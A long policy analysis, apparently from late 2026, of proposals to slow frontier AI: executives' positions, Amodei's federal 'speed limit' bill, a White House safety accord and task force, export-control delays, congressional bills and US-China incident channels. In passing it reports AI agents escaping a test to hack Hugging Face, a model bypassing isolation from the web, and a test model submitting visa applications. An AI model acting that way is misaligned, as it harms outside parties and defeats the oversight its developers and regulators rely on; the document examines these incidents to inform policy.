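**Elon Musk** posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that human-level AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He proposed that competitors test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried a limited version of this in 2025, when each tested the other's public models. Competitors have the skills and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, or to go easy on each other to protect their launches. Thorough tests would need access to unreleased models, which would help trailing companies copy the leaders. Musk's SpaceX owns xAI, which sells the Grok models, so his own company would test rivals' models and have its own tested by them.

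**Satya Nadella**, the chief executive of Microsoft, objected to control by a handful of firms. This is a fair criticism of Amodei's second step, since the companies that agreed on a speed limit would decide how quickly everyone else gets better AI. Government oversight and outside evaluators would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the frontier companies would still know more than their overseers. Microsoft is itself one of the handful, and it also gains if no model maker dominates, because it rents computing power to customers who use many different models.

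**Mustafa Suleyman**, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued that human-like models add to the risk. He has warned since 2025 that people who believe a system is conscious may campaign for its rights, which could make it harder to switch off. Any company can design products that don't imitate people, without a pause or a treaty. But this would not have helped with the agents at Hugging Face, which attacked computers without needing anyone's sympathy.

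**Mark Zuckerberg** of Meta argued that each company already has enough incentive and legal liability to be careful. Liability works well when victims can identify who harmed them and the company can afford to pay, but it works badly for catastrophes. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of harm can pay for at most a tenth of it, so fear of lawsuits gives it far too little reason to be careful. In his November essay, Amodei called for regulation on top of liability and opposed any law that would protect a company from lawsuits merely because it had followed the rules.

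Jensen Huang of Nvidia thought markets were sufficient and no new laws were needed. Markets punish a company whose product fails its customers, but Hugging Face was not a customer in OpenAI's test, and the agents attacked it when one of the models was not yet on sale. If AI research accelerates inside a laboratory, much of the danger likewise comes before customers can judge the product. Huang has a financial reason to oppose pacing, because Nvidia would lose sales if companies bought fewer chips for training. Amodei also has a reason to want rules that Anthropic already follows.

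| Leader | Position | What it means for China | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Outside evaluators, then legal limits on speed | Seeks coordination and strict chip controls | Claude models |
| Altman, OpenAI | Pacing without stopping | Wants a compact with Beijing | ChatGPT and other models |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Standards body that the industry funds | Covers Chinese companies only if they join | Gemini models, cloud computing |
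| Musk, SpaceX | Competitors test each other's models | Covers Chinese companies only if they share access | Grok models |
| Nadella, Microsoft | No control by a handful of firms | Puts no limit on China | Cloud computing, AI software |
| Suleyman, Microsoft | Avoid human-like models | Puts no limit on China | Cloud computing, AI software |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Rely on incentives and liability | No slowdown, so no loss of lead | Advertising, AI models |
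| Huang, Nvidia | Rely on markets, no new laws | No slowdown; Nvidia wants Chinese customers | AI chips |

Only Amodei and Altman proposed something that might slow China as well. The objection that a pause would help China doesn't apply to Zuckerberg and Huang, who would not slow America, but their position holds only if they are right that the danger is manageable.

### From essay to legislation

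On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a federal law with five elements:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the dangers each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Outsiders would check the models, and the law could block the training or use of a model that falls short.
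3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give them access like its employees'.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build better ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would govern how fast the most capable models improve.

The first element matters because the state laws already in force focus on release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Bloomberg reported that Amodei also wants the government to be able to temporarily halt development of advanced systems for safety reasons, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026). So although he rejects a general pause, he thinks the state should have the power to order one.

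He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws. "Any federal bill should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", he wrote (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Large companies usually prefer one national rule instead.

David Sacks objected that Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, could cover small developers. But the framework Anthropic published in June has a second test, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) points out. To be covered, a company would also need more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a wealthy laboratory that has no products for sale, whereas California's main duties do not apply to such a laboratory.

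### How the speed limit would work

The proposed wait would last 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend it. During that time, a company could run more tests and improve its safeguards while researchers continued to develop AI with older models.

Because the older models stay in use, the delay is shorter than the wait. Suppose the new model makes research *a* times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of *W* days, researchers get through work that would have taken *W*/*a* days with the new model, so they lose

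*W* × (1 − 1/*a*) days.

| Research speed with the new model | Time lost to a 14-day wait | Time lost to a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the old speed | 3 days | 18 days |
| Twice the old speed | 7 days | 45 days |
| Ten times the old speed | 13 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore slows research little while AI gives researchers only modest help, and more as the help grows. It also limits feedback, in which each model helps to build the next. A 90-day wait allows at most four such rounds a year, and a 14-day wait allows 26. The rule would not prevent one very large jump between two models. A company could also try to avoid it by claiming that a new model does not advance the frontier, so someone other than the company would have to decide whether it does.

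Anthropic set the 14-day rule for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) noted that this is shorter than the period Amodei recommends and took the difference as a sign of commercial pressure. The difference is also evidence against Zuckerberg's position, because Amodei believes in the remedy and runs the company, yet Anthropic has adopted less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants for everyone. He called the 14-day period an experiment that may grow longer.

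### What Anthropic has done voluntarily

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to safety and security, and was moving more than a hundred others, including several of its most senior research leads. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

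Moving senior researchers and postponing pretraining probably slow Anthropic's research. The pause in releases costs the company sales but, like OpenAI's delay of Astra, does not by itself slow research. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Radar Digital notes that smaller-scale research continued, so Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of progress.

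The harm to America's lead is even smaller. China gains on the United States only if the best American model arrives later, and OpenAI and Google did not stop. One company can slow down without endangering the national lead as long as a competitor is close behind, but for the same reason, its slowing down does little to delay frontier AI development.

Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, but technology stocks were recovering and a major index provider had added the company to its indexes. A single day's trading also cannot show what a longer delay would cost.

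Amodei defends staying in the race with a theory he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that a company that adopts good practices attracts talented people and customers, and competitors copy the practices to keep up. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies then often become interested in it. He admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

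Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the bargain is bad. In his view, Anthropic draws others into two races, one to better practices and one to superintelligence, and even its best practices are far from adequate. He also complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. The underlying disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not say what evidence would convince it.

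### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Amodei's first reason for slowing down is a factual claim, and the labs' evidence on it conflicts. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. When the Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the lab credited extra compute and organisational investment.

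But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. AI's help may have grown in the weeks between the company's report and the interview, or he may have been using the term more loosely. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, but he had little reason to contradict the report unless he thought things had changed.

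In November METR, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's claim supports Amodei's case for pacing, but it was also attractive to investors shortly before a share sale, so METR's finding deserves more weight.

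The two labs' results may differ partly because they use different baselines. DeepMind compared its progress with its own past trend, while METR's figure compares progress with and without AI. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much research as the last, and AI doubles what each researcher can do. Progress would then stay steady, but without AI it would have slowed by half. AI could therefore be helping a great deal even if the trend is steady, though a steady trend does count against the claim that progress has suddenly become much faster.

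Another possible explanation is that AI speeds up only part of the work. Let *f* be the share of research time that AI can help with and *k* the number of times faster it makes that share. The overall speed-up is then

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

If programming takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, research as a whole goes 1.8 times as fast. If programming takes a fifth of their time, research goes only 1.2 times as fast. Even instant programming could at most double the speed in the first case, because people would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. Labs with similar tools could therefore report different results, and a lab where AI writes nearly all the code could still be far from runaway progress.

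OpenAI's pretraining record is the best evidence of an actual acceleration. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, the company reported how well its successive base models predicted unseen company code, measured as loss (lower is better). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Researchers would normally expect a slowdown, since each tenfold increase in compute tends to reduce loss by less than the one before.

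That does not mean AI research is seven times faster. A given fall in loss can bring a large or small gain in useful abilities, and the record does not show whether AI or people found the better methods. OpenAI also chose which data to publish. Still, the change is too large to dismiss, and it fits Amodei's claim that something changed in 2026 better than DeepMind's steady index does.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All the authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI development a great deal. Previously, even the author with the shortest forecast had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The authors now also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all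 tasks before 2028.

The forecast's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. Because the forecast extrapolates from that speedup, it does not independently confirm it, and it could be badly wrong if experiments or chips become the bottleneck. The median expert in the LEAP survey that spring expected artificial general intelligence around 2050, under a somewhat different definition.

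AI is probably speeding up research substantially in at least one leading lab. It is much less certain that each gain makes the next one come sooner, the feedback that would make progress run out of control. Amodei agrees that models cannot yet build their successors without human help and understanding. His speed limit suits this uncertainty fairly well because it has little downside if the feedback is weak, while a full pause would have the same downside whether the feedback is weak or strong.

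### Amodei's exact position on China

A week after Part 2, several news outlets reported that Amodei supported a pause. The Fox Business article *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) gave the condition as a verifiable global freeze that includes China. This seems to contradict Part 2, where he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei wrote on 6 December that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes, we should do it", as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He thought such a pause was very unlikely, especially one that lasted long, but wanted to try for it.

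The two statements agree that a pause is unlikely to be feasible, but they are less consistent on whether it is desirable. Part 2 gave three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. If China joined a pause, that would remove only the first reason. A global pause would still delay new medicines, and nobody would need to stop if careful companies can build AI safely while they keep training.

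Amodei's support for a global pause implies that he thinks the time gained would outweigh the benefits delayed. He put that gain at a year or two of extra safety research, about what he had hoped in September that slowing down would provide. Part 2 is most naturally read as rejecting a pause only under present conditions, in which China would carry on. But he did not say so there, and readers had good reason to think "undesirable" covered every pause. On both dates, he advised against an American pause and recommended a slower pace and an attempt at an agreement.

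AsiaOne reported that Amodei thought a slowdown in both countries was more realistic than a joint pause. In his view, democracies would hold China back with security measures and export controls, while Beijing would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. Mowshowitz notes that in Part 2 Amodei also argued that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and backed three bills to tighten controls on chips.

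This makes the pause-helps-China argument weaker against his proposal than against a unilateral stop, but only if the controls slow Chinese companies more than they have so far, or Beijing fears AI enough to restrain companies it has spent years promoting. Supporting a global pause also requires little of Anthropic while he considers one so unlikely. The company's chip policy would hurt its Chinese competitors considerably, whether or not anyone agreed to slow down.

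## The White House accord and the case for racing ahead

Amodei's proposals need a federal law, but the federal government has mostly treated AI as a race with China. During 2026 it also asked developers for early access to new models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models, and persuaded six companies to sign a voluntary safety accord. Officials who argue that America must not slow down have therefore held up some releases.

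### The argument from Washington

The White House published its AI action plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. Three officials signed the introduction: the science adviser Michael Kratsios, David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. They said the president's aim was global AI dominance and wrote, "The AI race is America's to win". In a passage quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, Trump added that breakthroughs in technologies like AI could "reshape the global balance of power".

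The officials reasoned that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the most, economically and militarily. That ecosystem includes chips, data centres and the businesses that use AI, as well as frontier models. A country could train its most capable models more slowly and still lead in the other areas, at least until customers abroad found better models elsewhere. Their reasoning is therefore a better argument against limiting data centres than against slowing the development of frontier models.

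By September 2026 officials were answering calls for a slowdown. Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost America its edge over China. He also told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, had blamed regulation for the success of Kimi K3 and warned of queues for approval. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said China is substantially behind.

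Together these remarks make a better case than any of them alone. If AI changes the economy more than steam power did, the leading country could benefit for decades. China is behind, but K3 came close to the frontier within months. A law written for this year's models may be out of date before anyone can enforce it, while American companies would wait for approvals that no Chinese company needs. When somebody uses AI to cause harm, the police and the courts can respond.

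The case for racing ahead has weak points. Bessent's remark undermines Sacks's, because a rival that is far behind gives America time for precautions. The two men could both be right if the lead is large now and would shrink under regulation, but neither has said how much a particular rule would shrink it. Johnson's point about obsolete ideas supports keeping technical details out of a statute, but it is a poor reason to have no regulator, since an agency can update its tests more easily than Congress can pass another law.

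Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who used models for harm. Duball quotes him as saying, "I believe we are going to nab them." That is a reasonable plan for criminals who use AI, but it does little about agents that attack a company without anyone asking them to, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. In such cases there is no criminal to arrest, and an investigation begins only after the damage.

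Trump has also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). This affects the fourth premise of the pause-helps-China argument, that the two countries could not reach an agreement that binds both. If the US government will not seek such an agreement, any American slowdown has to be unilateral, and the government is partly responsible for the problem that critics of a unilateral slowdown raise. Officials could reply that China would cheat anyway, but that separate claim needs its own evidence.

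### What six companies signed

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology leaders: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord's title refers to artificial intelligence in general, not specifically to machines that outperform the best humans.

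Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
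2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. Managers keep the books, internal auditors test the procedures, an outside firm audits the results, and a board committee reads the reports. But investors can rely on those audits partly because the law requires them, a public body inspects the audit firms, and accountants broadly agree on what counts as an error. AI auditors have no settled standards of this kind. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a start-up called AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, and that the signatories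 agreed to meet regularly to write their own standards.

The signatories set no deadlines for any of the four layers, and the White House announced no way to enforce them. Nobody outside a company gained the power to stop a release. If an auditor found that a new model could escape from its test environment, the auditor would tell the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the fault. The company would break its promise if it released the model anyway, but it wouldn't violate any new rule. None of the four layers requires the company to show the auditor's findings to the government or the public.

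Several of the practices were not new. Deutscher points out that leading labs already had controls against cyberattacks by their models, and that OpenAI's model had bypassed one meant to isolate it from the web. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord could help when executives dismiss such warnings, because an internal team that reports to independent directors can tell them about the danger, provided the directors understand it and are willing to delay a product.

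Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" and called it "morally binding". Sacks credited Trump and posted that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu read as a declaration of success. Amodei stressed that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg said almost the same, though two weeks earlier he had argued that companies already had enough incentive and liability to be careful. People who agree that the accord is a first step may therefore want different things to follow it. Amodei wants a law that can block training, while Trump opposes federal legislation.

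Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the harm from AI would require liability, regulation and a change in the race that drives developers to make unsafe decisions. The accord changes that race very little. Every signatory can keep training at full speed, so the accord neither reduces America's lead nor gives safety researchers more time.

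The accord is also relevant to the complaint about regulatory capture. It places no burden on small companies, since none of them signed, but the signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. If Congress did so, six of the largest companies in the industry would have drafted the standards that their smaller competitors had to meet. Legislators could limit this risk by setting a revenue threshold, as California did, and by asking people outside the six companies to revise the standards.

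### What has happened since

On 4 October, Trump announced that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, would head a follow-up body called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which may be one reason the administration is comfortable with an approach borrowed from company accounts. Ferguson runs one of the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law, so his place on the task force may reassure companies that meet to write common standards, although it does not protect them from private lawsuits.

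The task force's first action followed an incident at Anthropic in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model the company was testing submitted visa applications. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that the task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour, and called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over them. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility".

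They did not announce a penalty, but companies that want government contracts or permission to sell abroad have reasons to take such a warning seriously. A reporting system would also help with a real problem, because Hugging Face contained the July attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. If developers must report escapes within hours, the government can warn other possible victims, although a company cannot report an escape it has not noticed.

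On 15 October the task force met and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and the control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that Clayton and the national cyber director would lead work on the accord, while the defence official Emil Michael would build the system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards). The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

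The companies accepted their first deadlines on 3 December, more than nine weeks after signing. Each of the six agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

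These dates are better than none, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor. But each company writes its own minimum standards, so the six sets could differ widely, and nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the board committee met. The directors might then review compliance with standards that had taken effect that day, without an outside assessment.

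Anthropic had less to do than some others because METR was already assessing it that autumn. An auditor under the accord could have much less access than the embedded evaluators Amodei wants. Whether the accord leads towards his proposal will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and publish.

### Delays the government controls

Trump had already signed an order on 2 June 2026 that encouraged developers of advanced models to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that officials gained no authority to approve or block a launch. The order also provided for classified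 benchmarks of AI models and a clearinghouse for information on AI and cybersecurity, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models for everyone until 1 July, probably because American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

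So officials who reject a slowdown accept delays that they control. These positions can be consistent. The export controls kept two powerful models away from foreign users, including any who wanted to distil them, which fits the aim of staying ahead of China. Anthropic itself wants tighter limits on distillation. Delaying a release also lets companies keep training models.

If the 30-day window delayed every American frontier model by the full 30 days and Chinese releases stayed on schedule, the publicly measured lead would fall from about 93 days to 63. The 90-day window in the earlier drafts would have removed nearly all of it. But the lead in what each country can build would barely change, and Chinese developers would also get their first look at each American model a month later. A company might lose no time if it handed the model over while finishing its own tests.

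| Measure | Binding? | Can the government delay a release? | Does it slow training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order on early access | No | Only if the developer agrees | No |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Yes | Yes, for 19 days in this case | No |
| White House accord | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| Amodei's proposed federal law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two of the officials' arguments are hard to reconcile with what the government did. Sacks's warning about queues applies as much to a 30-day review as to one that Congress requires. After signing the accord, Trump said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex, but his June order had provided for government testing. If officials can test models for cyberattack skills in secret, complexity alone is a weak objection to testing them under a published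 law.

The secrecy around the administration's framework for reviewing frontier models is itself a drawback. In September a coalition asked the administration to publish the framework. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that Congress needs to see it before writing its own rules and that the public should be able to oversee the reviewers. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

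Some details of how officials test for dangerous abilities should stay secret, since a foreign government could use them, but that does not justify hiding who decides, on what grounds, or how a company can appeal. Companies cannot plan for unexpected orders the way they can for published rules, and a new competitor with one product would suffer more from 19 days without sales than Anthropic did. Discretion also makes people suspect favouritism when officials use it against a company that the president's supporters dislike. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman". The June controls may have had nothing to do with politics, but outsiders cannot check without knowing the criteria.

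There is little sign that the withdrawal hurt the American lead, which Raschka put at about three months in both July and December. This is only weak evidence that such delays are harmless, because the interruption was short and did not stop Anthropic's research. A long series of delays could reduce the revenue that pays for the next models.

### Two bills in Congress

Congress could replace this discretion with law, but at the end of September Duball described Congress as at an impasse, with Trump still opposed to federal legislation. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Two proposals from opposite sides of politics differ widely on what the law should be.

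Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, has a bill on the capability to halt dangerous AI systems. The objection that a pause would help China has little force here, because America can have this capability without using it. Being able to stop a system would not slow America down, just as installing an emergency switch does not reduce a factory's output. A working switch would also make racing somewhat safer.

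Making the switch work is harder. Somebody has to notice the danger, have the authority to act, and act faster than the system does. OpenAI had the ability to shut down its models in July, and later did, but nobody there stopped the agents during the attack. A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied, a limit that California's SB 1047 took into account. Control of the switch is a political problem too, because a company may hesitate to stop a product that earns billions, and the president could use the switch against a company he dislikes, repeating the dispute over the June withdrawal with higher stakes.

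Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez propose a moratorium on building new AI data centres until national safeguards are in place. Sanders has separately called for a pause that includes China. Data centres are large and hard to hide, so the government could enforce a building ban more easily than a limit on software. Companies could still train models in existing data centres, so the moratorium would slow AI only gradually and would be a poor response to a danger that might arrive within months.

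The China objection is stronger against this bill than against most safety rules, because the bill limits compute, where America's advantage is greatest. If America has ten times as much compute as China and stops adding more, while China doubles its stock every year, the advantage falls to fivefold after one year and to two and a half times after two. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years of progress, as Scott Alexander estimated, each halving shortens the lead by about four to seven months. American companies might avoid some of this loss by building abroad, but then the ban would move the data centres without slowing AI much.

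Trump has also invoked China against opponents of data centres, saying it was driving their anger. Residents disagreed, according to a South China Morning Post report that The Star carried in September. It is fair to investigate who funds a campaign, but a town's objection to a building project can be sound even if it pleases a foreign government.

The bill would also risk an unusually direct form of regulatory capture. Google, Microsoft and Amazon already own many data centres. A ban on new ones would make that computing power scarcer and more expensive, so start-ups that rent it would pay the owners more for what they had already built. Congress could reduce this effect by reserving some capacity for smaller developers, much as California planned to do with its public computing cluster.

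## The Trump-Xi summit and whether China is racing

President Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. But on 25 September 2026, four days before he signed the White House accord, his administration announced a dialogue with Beijing about AI risks and a channel for the two governments to report incidents to each other. These talks are relevant to the first premise of the argument that a pause would help China, which is that a pause would bind American companies but not Chinese ones.

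The practical question is whether Chinese developers would carry on at full speed during a pause. People who argue about this often mix up whether China is racing towards superintelligence now, whether it would slow down if the United States did, and whether it would keep a promise to slow down. Whether a country is racing now does not determine whether it would stop on fair terms or keep its word.

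### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on new safety talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is a reason to hold them even with a rival it does not trust.

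The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry announced it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent handled AI for the American side. Because trade negotiators are in charge, either side could try to exchange a concession on AI safety for one on tariffs or chips.

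Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists AI seventh of the eight results. According to the list, the two countries would set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and establish a channel for AI incidents.

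The American text is almost the same, apart from the vocabulary. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the channel the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises the next exchange "by November". The White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but Xinhua's list refers only to AI. Since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, the two texts probably cover the same systems, but an agreement with real obligations would need a common definition.

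Neither text mentions slowing down or any duty to test models. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the two presidents had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to keep relations stable.

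The incident channel could still be useful. If escaped American agents broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and both kept building missiles. Such a channel makes an accidental war less likely but does not change the speed of the race.

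Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. Chinese negotiators apparently saw the same gap. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiating team, who said that time had been short in September and that the details would have to wait until November. It names three subjects for that session:

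1. **Grading risks.** The two sides would agree on what counts as a major risk and which behaviour by a model amounts to a serious loss of control.
2. **Reporting incidents.** They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report.
3. **Widening the talks.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries would be heard.

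This agenda is sensible, though it is a commentator's account of what one side hoped to discuss. The second item goes further than anything in the September texts because it includes consequences for silence. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the same commentator that federal cooperation might be slow and that California could go first.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

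On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The same site's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. A week after Bessent spoke, it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

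Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the official account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. On the same day, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

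BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a more substantial result, but did not say what the guardrails were. The official Chinese account mentions no such agreement, though Beijing would have had strong reason to publicise one. It is safer to assume that the presidents expressed interest in guardrails but did not agree on any.

It is also unclear whether the promised November session took place. The Korea Times had guessed that the "next exchange" meant the presidents' meeting. If so, the session may have been only a few minutes of that hour. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for November. The official Chinese account of the meeting does not mention a session of the dialogue or a working channel. The presidents are due to meet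 again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

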